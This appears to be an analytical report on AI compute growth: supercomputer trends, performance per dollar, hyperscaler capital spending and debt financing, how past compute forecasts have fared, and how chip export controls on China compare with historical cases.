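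Discounts are a likely source of such an error. In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, which cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. In March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which cost an estimated $7 billion. Colossus had 57 times the performance for 35 times the money, so spending's share of the growth would be 88%. But Oak Ridge reportedly got its Summit GPUs at nearly half price. If Summit had cost $400 million, the share would be 71%. Companies owned 40% of the performance in the dataset in 2019 and 80% in 2025, so the trend may partly reflect a shift toward buyers with smaller discounts. In that case, performance per dollar improved somewhat faster than 1.3 times a year.

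### Supercomputers before the AI boom

Scientific supercomputers have a much longer record. The Top500 list has ranked the fastest machines twice a year since 1993 by how quickly they solve a large set of equations using 64-bit numbers. Submission is voluntary, so the list omits many machines owned by large technology companies.

Pilz and colleagues report that the performance of the top machine on this list grew 1.45 times a year between 1994 and 2023. They calculated this from a doubling time of 1.87 years in a study by Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024), in *Green HPC*, but the resulting rate is too low for the top machine. The fastest computer on the first list did 59.7 billion operations a second, and the fastest in 2023, Oak Ridge's Frontier, did 1.194 × 10^18. That is a 20-million-fold increase in 30 years, or about 1.75 times a year. At 1.45 times a year, the increase would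 have been only about 70,000-fold.

The lower rate does fit the last ten years of that period. China's Tianhe-2 took first place in June 2013 with 33.9 × 10^15 operations a second. The top machine's speed grew by a factor of about 1.9 a year in the 20 years before that and about 1.4 a year in the ten years after. AI supercomputers grew faster than either rate, but the comparison is rough because their speeds are 16-bit peaks, while the top machines' are measured at 64 bits.

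*The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015), by the list's editors, examines what drove the earlier growth by looking at new machines that used ordinary processors without GPUs or similar chips.

| Yearly growth | Before 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors per machine | 1.29 times | 1.07 times |
| Performance per processor | 1.45 times | 1.45 times |
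| The two multiplied | 1.87 times | 1.55 times |
| Slowest machine on the list | 1.91 times | 1.55 times |

Processors kept improving at the same rate even though clock speeds had stalled, because manufacturers put more cores on each one. The performance of whole machines grew more slowly because buyers nearly stopped increasing the number of processors in each machine.

The slowdown reached the top of the list about five years later. In June 2014 the nine fastest machines were the same as six months earlier, and the list's compilers called the overall growth rate a historical low, as The Register (2014) reported.

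According to The Next Platform (2019), Strohmaier blamed the delay in a 2019 talk on the end of Dennard scaling, after which each new generation of processors gave buyers less than they had come to expect. The companies that owned most of the slower machines responded at once by postponing purchases or buying smaller systems. Government laboratories had fairly stable yearly budgets, so they saved for an extra year or two and bought bigger machines. But replacing a computer every five years instead of every four gives a laboratory a one-time increase of 25% in its budget for each machine, and by 2013 the laboratories couldn't stretch the interval much further.

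Electricity was another obstacle. *TOP500 Meanderings* (Feldman, 2017) pointed out that once a computer uses all the power its building can supply, the owner must construct a larger building, wait for more efficient chips or rent computing elsewhere. Tianhe-2 already drew 17.8 megawatts.

The 2015 study and the 2019 talk aren't fully consistent. If performance per processor kept growing at the same rate, buyers should have been disappointed only if processors also became more expensive or used more power. The Top500 list doesn't record prices, so we can't tell from it how much of the slowdown came from tight budgets and how much from worse value.

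Budgets for the largest machines rose later. Frontier, the top machine in November 2022, was 7.7 times as fast as Summit, the top machine four years earlier, according to Benhari and colleagues. Pilz and colleagues put Frontier's cost at $600 million and Summit's at $200 million. On those figures, Oak Ridge spent three times as much on Frontier and got 2.6 times the performance per dollar, so higher spending accounted for just over half of the gain.

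### Performance per dollar since 2023

Epoch AI has measured performance per dollar directly for AI chips. For each quarter from 2023 through 2025, it divided the combined total processing performance (TPP) of the chips sold, across 24 types, by what buyers paid, in 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), which is a doubling every 1.7 years.

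Most of the growth in performance per dollar came at the end of the period. It rose by only about 6% a year until the middle of 2024, because buyers were mostly buying the H100, whose price fell slowly, from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At the end of 2025, the two main Blackwell products gave 1.8 and 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100.

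The 49% is therefore an average of a flat period and a jump. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. Three years of data include only one change of generation, so they are weak evidence of how often such jumps come or how large the next will be. The confidence interval probably understates this uncertainty.

Nvidia's profit margins affect the result too. In the last quarter of 2025, its chips accounted for about 80% of the spending that Epoch AI tracked. Google's TPU v6e gave about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but part of that advantage comes from how Epoch AI measures prices. For Nvidia, it uses the selling price, which includes Nvidia's profit, while for Google and Amazon it uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. An outside customer would probably pay more than that for a TPU.

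If the margin is the share of the price left after production costs, then

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

A chip sold at a 75% margin is priced at four times its production cost, while one sold at a 60% margin is priced at two and a half times. If the margin fell from 75% to 60% (figures chosen only for illustration), performance per dollar would rise by 60% without any improvement in the chip. Competition could produce gains of this kind, but only until margins shrink to what chip designers need to stay in business.

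Epoch AI's quarterly figures also show how much of the growth in computing power came from higher spending and how much from better value for money, across all the AI chips it tracked. The table compares this split with the one for the largest machines.

| Hardware | Period | Performance, growth per year | Spending, growth per year | Performance per dollar, growth per year | Share from spending |
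|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers (Pilz and colleagues) | 2019 to early 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.9 times | 1.3 times | 70% |
| Top500 leader, Summit to Frontier | 2018 to 2022 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 54% |
| All tracked AI chips (Epoch AI) | Q1 2023 to Q4 2025 | 3.8 times | 2.7 times | 1.4 times | 75% |
| All tracked AI chips (Epoch AI) | Q4 2023 to Q4 2024 | 3.6 times | 2.5 times | 1.4 times | 71% |
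| All tracked AI chips (Epoch AI) | Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 2.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 43% |

Over several years, bigger budgets contribute most to the growth of the largest computers, but better chips can contribute more in a year when buyers move to a new generation. Chips contributed more than spending in 2025 but very little in 2023.

### Limits that better chips don't meet

The split matters because spending and performance per dollar can stop growing for different reasons. If budgets for the largest machines stayed flat and performance per dollar kept growing by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year, those machines would become three to five times as fast in four years. A factor of 2.5 a year would make them 39 times as fast.

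Power sets a similar limit. The electricity needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025, while their performance per watt rose by only 34% a year, according to Pilz and colleagues. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American households. An owner who couldn't get more electricity could still replace old chips with newer ones, but performance would grow by only about a third each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the time to build a one-gigawatt data centre at about two years. Pilz and colleagues expect power to become the main constraint before money or chip production does.

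Money is the other limit, and most of the spending comes from five American companies: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI found that from the spring of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment, grew about 23% a year, while their capital spending on buildings and equipment grew about 70% a year. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

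The time a company has left on such trends is

years = ln(cash flow ÷ spending) ÷ ln(1.70 ÷ 1.23)

A company that spends half its cash flow would be spending all of it in about 2.1 years, and one that spends a quarter would take about 4.2 years. On their individual trends, Oracle had already reached that point by June 2026 and Amazon was about to, while Alphabet and Meta would reach it in 2027 and Microsoft in 2028. The date for the companies combined shifts by about three months depending on which data go into the fit.

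Capital spending can quickly use up a company's surplus cash. Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30% to $148.5 billion in the year to March 2026, but its free cash flow, what remains after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). The Decoder reported that Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds. Analysts at FactSet (2026) also describe large leasing arrangements.

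A company can keep investing after it crosses the line. All five are profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over several years. But a company that has used up its cash flow has to draw on savings or raise money from lenders or shareholders, who may want evidence that the investment will pay off.

Wall Street analysts expect the growth in spending to end soon. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the large cloud companies rising from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. The consensus is about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year through 2030. If AI hardware kept a constant share of that spending, the amount of compute bought each year would grow only as fast as performance per dollar. Analysts' recent forecasts have been far too low,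 though. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web.

### Can borrowing keep budgets growing?

People in the industry disagree about whether money is already the tightest limit. The Information reported that capital was emerging as the main bottleneck, ahead of chips. It cited Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the typical up-front cost at $38 billion.

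Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that financing is unlikely to limit AI compute soon. Its evidence is that Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure project in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed almost $50 billion of debt to the project.

About $34.5 billion of that debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the loans with interest, and the machines serve as collateral. Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs and profits when more of them sell, has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Five similar companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build data centres, with Google backing the debt.

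The interest rates give some idea of how risky lenders think the project is. The largest part of the TPU debt, $24 billion, has Broadcom's support and pays 5.75%. Another $4.5 billion has no such support and pays 8.5%. Broadcom's promise is worth at most the difference of 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on $24 billion, because part of the higher rate compensates holders of the unsupported debt for being repaid last. So lenders will finance an AI company without a guarantee, but they charge much more and have done so only for a small part of the total.

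Anthropic's later growth made the loans look safer. Its annualized revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026. Revenue has so far kept up with its spending on compute, which, according to *The finances of AI*, has grown about fourfold a year, to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

But this is one successful company, and its $50 billion of debt, borrowed over more than a year, is small compared with the more than $700 billion that the largest cloud companies planned to spend in 2026. The guarantees also depend on AI demand, as the loans do, so if demand fell, Broadcom and Google would lose sales at about the time they had to honor them. Lenders haven't yet seen a year of disappointing AI revenue.

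The argument that financing will be easy also concerns the near term. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a large acceleration in compute production would require dramatic economic changes. Even without an acceleration, spending that grew by 70% a year would pass $8 trillion within four years, more than a quarter of annual US economic output.

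## How accurate have forecasts of AI compute been?

Forecasts of AI compute have been both too high and too low. A trend line that OpenAI published in 2018 was tens of thousands of times too high by 2025. Another, which started from the largest AI computer of March 2025, was too low eighteen months later. Forecasts for the next quarter or year have come much closer. The boldest forecasts are for 2030, so nobody can fully score them yet.

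Four of the forecasts in the table are about training large models. They come from Amodei and Hernandez's *AI and Compute* (OpenAI, 2018), Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Lohn and Musser's policy brief, also called *AI and Compute* (Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2022), and Sevilla and colleagues' *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024). Cotra's report estimated when training a transformative AI system might become affordable. The other three forecasts are about the largest machines and the money spent on them. They are the 2025 extrapolation by Pilz and colleagues and two Epoch AI publications, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) and *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*.

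| Forecast | Date | Method | Prediction | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez | May 2018 | Trend line | Training compute could keep doubling every 3.4 months for several years | Doubled every 5.2 months since 2020 |
| Cotra | 2020 | Price trend and judgement | Price of compute halves every 2.5 years; $1 billion training run by 2025 | Price about right; roughly $0.7 billion |
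| Lohn and Musser | January 2022 | Trend line set against GDP | The 3.4-month trend would cost more than US output by about 2026, so it must slow | It slowed |
| Sevilla and colleagues | August 2024 | Estimates of four physical limits | A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is feasible by 2030 | Due 2030; largest known run 5 × 10^26 |
| Pilz and colleagues | 2025 | Trend line | Largest machine in 2030: 2 million chips, $200 billion, 9 GW | Due 2030; about eight months ahead |
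| Epoch AI | November 2025 | Construction and permits | Colossus 2 reaches 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026 | About 1.5 million |
| Epoch AI | February 2026 | Trend line, one quarter ahead | $155.1 billion of capital spending in Q1 2026 | $156.1 billion |

### Training runs

Amodei and Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and late 2017, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year. They argued that this trend could continue for several more years because the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars and companies could afford far more.

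The last point in their series was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that took roughly 2 × 10^23 operations to train. Another 27 doublings would have led to a training run of about 3 × 10^31 operations by mid-2025. The largest known run by then was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 according to Epoch AI, or some 50,000 times smaller. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Using all of them to train one model at 40% of their peak speed, the forecast run would have taken about a century.

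Much of the early growth was possible because researchers started out using far fewer chips than they could have. AlexNet, the image classifier at the start of the series, trained on two gaming GPUs for less than a week. Researchers could go from two chips to hundreds within a few years, but they couldn't repeat that increase at the same pace. Since 2020, training compute has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI.

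Lohn and Musser calculated that if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run would cost more than annual US GDP by about 2026. A rough calculation gives a similar date. If the largest run cost $5 million in 2020 and GDP is $23 trillion, the cost would have to grow by a factor of 4.6 million to match GDP. That is about 22 doublings, which would take a little over six years. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still double about three times a year, and the date would come only about a year later.

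They correctly concluded that growth had to slow, though it had already slowed by the time they published. Like Borkar's calculation of heat in processors, theirs showed that several trends couldn't all continue, which is safer than predicting a date.

Cotra's assumptions have held up better than the trend line. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, which almost exactly matches the 1.3-fold yearly improvement in compute per dollar in the leading AI supercomputers, though Epoch AI estimates faster improvement for chips sold since 2023.

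She also assumed that someone would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. As a rough check, Grok 4's training run would have taken about 350 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, or about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $700 million.

Her assumption about spending in later years may turn out much too low. She assumed that spending would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. At that rate, spending would take about 16 years to grow from $1 billion to $300 billion, roughly 1% of American output. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have recently grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and at that rate the same growth would take less than five years.

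As well as extrapolating past growth, Sevilla and colleagues estimated how far electricity, chip manufacturing, training data and the time chips need to exchange results would each let training grow. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. To reach that size from Grok 4 in mid-2025, the largest run would have to grow about 3.3-fold a year for five years, which is slower than the recent rate. Companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, so progress is hard to track. Grok 4 was apparently still the largest known run in the spring of 2026, which could mean either that growth paused or that companies became more secretive.

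The study also forecast that output of AI chips would grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year, according to Pilz and colleagues. They cite reports implying that Nvidia made between 2 million and about 4 million H100s in 2024. If Nvidia makes 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, as Epoch AI estimates, its output will have grown by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 a year. That is roughly in the forecast range, but it doesn't include the increase in each chip's computing power.

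### Eighteen months of the 2025 extrapolation

Pilz and colleagues extended the growth of the leading AI supercomputers to June 2030. Their starting point was xAI's Colossus, which in March 2025 did 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. After t years the trend implies

value = starting value × (yearly growth)^t

For September 2026, t is 1.5. The largest site to compare with is Colossus 2, from the same owner, which now calls itself SpaceXAI.

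| Measure | Colossus, March 2025 | Yearly growth | Trend for September 2026 | Colossus 2, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 200,000 | 2.5 times | 790,000 | 1,475,000 |
| Power, whole site | 300 MW | 2.0 times | 850 MW | about 1,320 MW |
| Chips | 200,000 | 1.6 times | 405,000 | about 590,000 |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | 1.9 times | $18 billion | about $28 billion |

Colossus 2's size in H100-equivalents comes from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives Colossus 2's IT power, the capacity for the computing hardware alone, as 946 MW. The 300 MW for Colossus also includes cooling and other overheads, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. To estimate total power, Epoch AI usually multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others. Multiplying by 1.4 gives about 1,320 MW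 for Colossus 2, 56% more than the 850 MW the trend implied.

The last two entries in that column are rougher, and both depend on the rows above. The chip count assumes that Colossus 2 uses only Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. The cost uses Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt of IT power.

On each measure, Colossus 2 was seven to ten months early, reaching a size that the trend predicted for the late spring or summer of 2027. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and even at the bottom of that range the site would be larger than the trend predicted. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of the site's IT power to 1,246 MW but barely changed its estimate of compute, so the power figure is still unsettled.

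The comparison of computing power is rough because H100-equivalents are based on low-precision arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues converted at 16 bits in their extrapolation, while Epoch AI converts at 8 bits. The choice matters little for these two sites, since a Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as many operations as an H100 in either format. It affects the growth rate more, because older chips were not built for 8-bit numbers. The computing power of the largest company-owned machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year at 16 bits, and by a factor of 3.0 a year at each chip's best precision. The faster rate would put the trend at about 1.04 million H100-equivalents, still well below Colossus 2.

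The buildings of a data centre may not all be used to train the same model, so a site can pass 1 million H100-equivalents without anyone having a training cluster of that size.

How accurate the forecast looks depends on when it is tested, because the record for the largest site grows in jumps. Epoch AI finds that the record has grown 3.3 times a year since August 2024, with simulations that allow for errors in the data giving 2.3 to 5.1. In June 2026 it expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If that is right, the 2.5-fold trend will catch up with the record, reaching about 2 million H100-equivalents in September 2027. Two much larger sites, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion, should then put the record ahead of the trend again, at 3.5 million and 3.7 million by January 2028.

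Being ahead of the forecast in 2026 isn't much evidence that the largest single machine will need 9 GW in 2030. The largest site under construction that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 to 3.2 GW of total power. That is close to the trend for that date, but the largest site would then have to triple in two years to reach 9 GW. Pilz and colleagues expected that companies short of power might spread a training run over several sites. In that case, the forecast for the largest single machine could be wrong even if total training compute stayed on trend.

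### How the measured growth rates moved

Forecasts start from measured growth rates, and the measured rate for the world's AI compute changed a good deal during 2026. In January, Epoch AI reported that total computing capacity had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. In October, it estimated that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023.

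The January figure sounds like growth in the stock of chips, and the October one measures sales. But according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, the researchers fitted the January trend to quarterly sales too. So the two figures differ mainly in the years they cover. If sales grow 6-fold in one year and 2.5-fold in each of the next two, the average is

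(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) ≈ 3.3

The January rate therefore covered a period that included one exceptional year, when the H100 arrived just after ChatGPT. Extending that rate for four years gives 119-fold growth in quarterly sales, compared with 39-fold at 2.5 times a year.

Growth in the stock slows later than growth in sales. Suppose companies sell 1, 6, 15 and 37.5 units in four successive years, bringing the total sold to 1, 7, 22 and 59.5 units. In the last year sales grow 2.5-fold and the stock grows 2.7-fold, because the stock is still catching up with the earlier surge. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports the same pattern for 2025, when the stock tripled and newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold.

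Gaps in the data may also have raised the January figure. Epoch AI's sales estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers. Unless the researchers corrected for the missing companies, the 2022 total was too low and the estimated growth since then too high. If the missing companies had 40% of the market in 2022, which is near the upper end of what is plausible, the correction would lower the growth rate from 3.3 times a year to about 2.8.

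Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the apparent slowdown was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia hadn't yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips when the data ended in July 2026. Growth can pick up quickly when a new generation ships. The number of Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped rose about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, and their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer chips were more powerful (Epoch AI).

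### Spending and construction forecasts

The most accurate short-range forecast was of capital spending. In February 2026, Epoch AI extended the 70% yearly growth in spending by the five big American technology companies and projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter. The companies spent $156.1 billion, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026), so the error was under 1%. A forecast of no change from the previous quarter's $140.6 billion would have been off by about 10%. Epoch AI judged its own forecast, but *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (Goldman, 2026) gives more than $130 billion for the same quarter without Oracle, which is consistent with Epoch AI's total.

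The trend line gave $770 billion for all of 2026. Forecasts based on company and analyst expectations were lower. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* reported a widely shared forecast of just over $600 billion for the same five companies. By February, they had committed to between $660 billion and $690 billion, according to Patience's *AI Capex 2026* (2026). Even without growth after the first quarter, the year's total would be $624 billion. Microsoft later set its own 2026 figure at $190 billion, compared with an average analyst estimate of $152 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Big Tech's AI spending plans reach $725 billion*).

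Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its $190 billion in spending to higher prices for memory and other components. When prices rise, each dollar buys less compute, so a compute forecast can be too high even if the spending forecast it is based on is accurate or too low.

In November 2025, Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and company timelines to forecast the size and timing of individual sites. Its forecasts were right more often about size than about dates. It expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and later estimated it at 1.475 million. It also expected five sites to pass 1 GW of total power between January and July.

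| Site | Expected to pass 1 GW | IT power, November 2026 | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | January | 1,037 MW | about 1.2 GW |
| Colossus 2 | February | 946 MW | about 1.3 GW |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March (borderline) | 636 MW | 0.8–0.9 GW |
| Meta Prometheus | May | 676 MW | 0.8–0.9 GW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July | 824 MW | 1.0–1.2 GW |

Three of the five had reached about 1 GW by November, and all three seem to have been late. New Carlisle was about two months late, judging by when its compute reached the level Epoch AI associates with 1.1 GW. Colossus 2 probably passed 1 GW around July, five months late.

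Data center completion dates slip more the further ahead they are forecast. Epoch AI expected the first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin to open in March 2026, and it opened in about April. Epoch AI also expected the whole site to be running by September 2027, but a year later it had moved its estimate to the second quarter of 2028.

### Why short forecasts do better

The simplest reason that forecasts get worse over longer periods is that errors in the growth rate compound. A forecast that assumes compute grows 3.3-fold a year when the true rate is 2.5-fold will be 7% too high after one quarter and four times the true value after five years. Random shocks also accumulate, and the error formula for trend forecasts allows for this.

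Advance commitments also help forecasters. The owner of a gigawatt site has to obtain permits, install cooling equipment and order chips well before it opens, so a forecaster who can see the foundations knows roughly how large the site will be. These commitments also reveal pauses that a smooth trend line would miss. For example, the record for a single site will probably stay flat from the summer of 2026 to late 2027.

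But the spending forecast doesn't fit this explanation, because it extended a trend line and did better than forecasts based on companies' plans. Plans tend to be too low in a boom, since companies add projects during the year and prices rise. So the evidence supports forecasting over a short horizon more clearly than forecasting from orders and construction. It is also thin, covering one quarter of spending and a few sites, all scored by the organisation that made the forecasts.

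Construction data are most useful for catching changes in the trend over the next two years or so. They can't replace trend lines for 2030, because construction has not started at many of the sites that will matter then. Forecasts that far ahead depend on judging how long companies can keep increasing their spending, and the 2018 forecast got a version of that question wrong.

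## Where does the comparison with AI compute today hold, and where does it fail?

Past controls are a good guide to how long AI chips take to replace, but a poor one to how China will cope without them. Even fewer companies can make AI chips than could make the machine tools and materials that governments withheld before. But Chinese engineers get far more out of limited hardware than Soviet planners did, and Chinese companies have been able to rent chips they couldn't import. Machine tools also last for decades, while most of the world's AI computing power is less than a year old.

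| Feature | Earlier cases | AI compute in 2026 | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Often several, in different countries | One for EUV, three for HBM, one dominant foundry | Yes, and control is tighter now |
| Substitution | Months for materials, a decade or more for complex machines | Probably after 2030 | Yes, for complex machines |
| Target's skill | Soviet industry copied slowly | China designs chips and strong models | No |
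| Allies' interests | Little trade with the target | China is a major customer | Partly |
| Buyers | Spread over many firms and countries | Five American firms own most of the compute | No |
| Remote use | Impossible for a machine tool | Common | No |
| Software ties | Weak for materials | Strong but loosening | Partly |

### Suppliers and substitutes

Several allied countries could make the milling machines that the Soviets bought, but no such group of rivals makes EUV scanners or the newest AI processors. American law also reaches further than it did under CoCom. Gregory Allen of CSIS thinks the December 2024 rules could cover every company's chipmaking tools, according to *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics. But Washington exempted the Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, so it still needs their governments to cooperate.

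South Korea replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride quickly because other companies already knew how to make it. China can already make AI processors, though weaker ones than Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced fabs to process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If Huawei got all of that capacity, it would have tens of millions of processor dies a year, but it doesn't have enough memory to go with them.

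In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, and Huawei makes chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s that year. That is only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

McGuire claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. This is plausible only if we count just the chips with Chinese-made HBM, for which Epoch AI estimates that the gap with Nvidia in 2026 is about 200-fold. For all of Huawei's chips, the gap is about 25-fold, so a hundredfold increase would more than close it.

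Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. Martijn Rasser, an analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, said that date was not credible for leading-edge chips, and China's record on such targets supports his view.

### A more capable target

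Soviet factories were slow to copy the Western products they obtained, but China has been faster. According to Allen, SMIC was selling 7 nm chips made without EUV lithography by July 2022, and perhaps a year earlier. TSMC had started volume production at 7 nm in 2018, so the lag was three or four years.

Producing 7 nm chips in quantity has been harder. Allen also reports that the controls held SMIC's 7 nm output to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, instead of the hundreds of thousands it had planned.

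Chinese engineers have also found ways to work with weaker hardware. Nvidia's H800 had slow connections to other chips, so DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. Huawei plans to connect up to 8,192 chips in one system, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. Huawei doesn't publish the figures needed to judge how well distant chips in the system can exchange data, and its engineers have to work around the delays. These methods recover some of the lost performance, but they require more chips and more engineering time.

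China can also retaliate in ways the Soviet Union could not. Besides minerals, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) points to Chinese circuit boards in electronics sold worldwide, and warns that the United States may soon depend on China for older chips. Controls that push Chinese investment into older nodes could hasten that dependence.

### Allies and buyers

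CoCom's members quarrelled even though they traded little with the Soviet bloc. By contrast, ASML, the company whose cooperation matters most today, made 29% of its 2023 sales in China, according to ICLE.

Allies also want to know that Washington will keep its own rules. The Trump administration dropped the AI diffusion rule and allowed H200 sales while Congress was pushing for tighter controls through the Chip Security Act. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that this leaves supply-chain partners unable to plan even for the short term. A Dutch minister who asks ASML to give up Chinese customers has a weaker case if Nvidia is regaining its own.

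Taiwan has different interests. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that cooperation on chips strengthens Taiwan's "silicon shield" by giving Americans more reason to defend the island. That reason could weaken if Taiwan's companies moved enough production to Arizona.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that only a coalition can match China's combination of a protected home market and huge production capacity. AI chips are an exception for now because American demand is so large. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

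Demand from these buyers lets suppliers do without Chinese sales. ICLE cites SemiAnalysis's finding that toolmakers replaced lost Chinese sales with orders from elsewhere within a few quarters. Japan's hydrogen fluoride makers had no comparable boom to sell into in 2019. If the five companies cut their budgets, though, the loss of Chinese customers would hurt Nvidia and the toolmakers much more, and they would probably lobby harder to get those customers back.

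### Renting chips and changing software

An AI developer can use chips in another country, whereas the Soviets needed the milling machines in their own shipyard. At the end of 2025, two of the largest users, OpenAI and Anthropic, had access to about 1.74 million and 1.19 million H100-equivalents, nearly all rented, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2026 Anthropic rented all of xAI's first Colossus site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, in a single deal.

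China's share of AI compute is hard to measure. The 10% estimate comes from customs records and Chinese production, so it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that American officials can't know how China uses compute unless providers have to identify their customers.

Renting out compute also gives a government leverage that selling chips does not, because a cloud provider can end a customer's access in a day, much as SWIFT can disconnect a bank. A government that allows rentals under licence can therefore still withdraw access later. The American rule of November 2026 uses this power.

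Software ties customers to Nvidia more tightly than anything tied South Korea to Japanese chemicals. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's software platform, CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. That gap matters because, according to Epoch AI, the choice of software alone can change a chip's real speed more than tenfold.

A Chinese developer that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips has to rewrite and retune its code, but it does most of that work only once. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Ascend, and Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) reports that another Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5, relied entirely on Chinese chips. Software leverage may therefore be like Japan's leverage over hydrogen fluoride, strong the first time it is used and much weaker the second.

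### Most of the world's AI compute is new

A cut-off takes effect sooner when the target needs to keep buying. Suppose sales of compute have grown by a factor of g every year for some time, and chips last L years. The share of the stock that is less than a years old is then

share = (1 − g^(−a)) ÷ (1 − g^(−L))

Compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, if chips never wore out, 60% of all compute would be less than a year old (1 − 1/2.5) and 84% less than two years old (1 − 1/6.25). If chips lasted five years, these shares would be only slightly higher, at 61% and 85%, because chips more than five years old would be a tiny part of the total.

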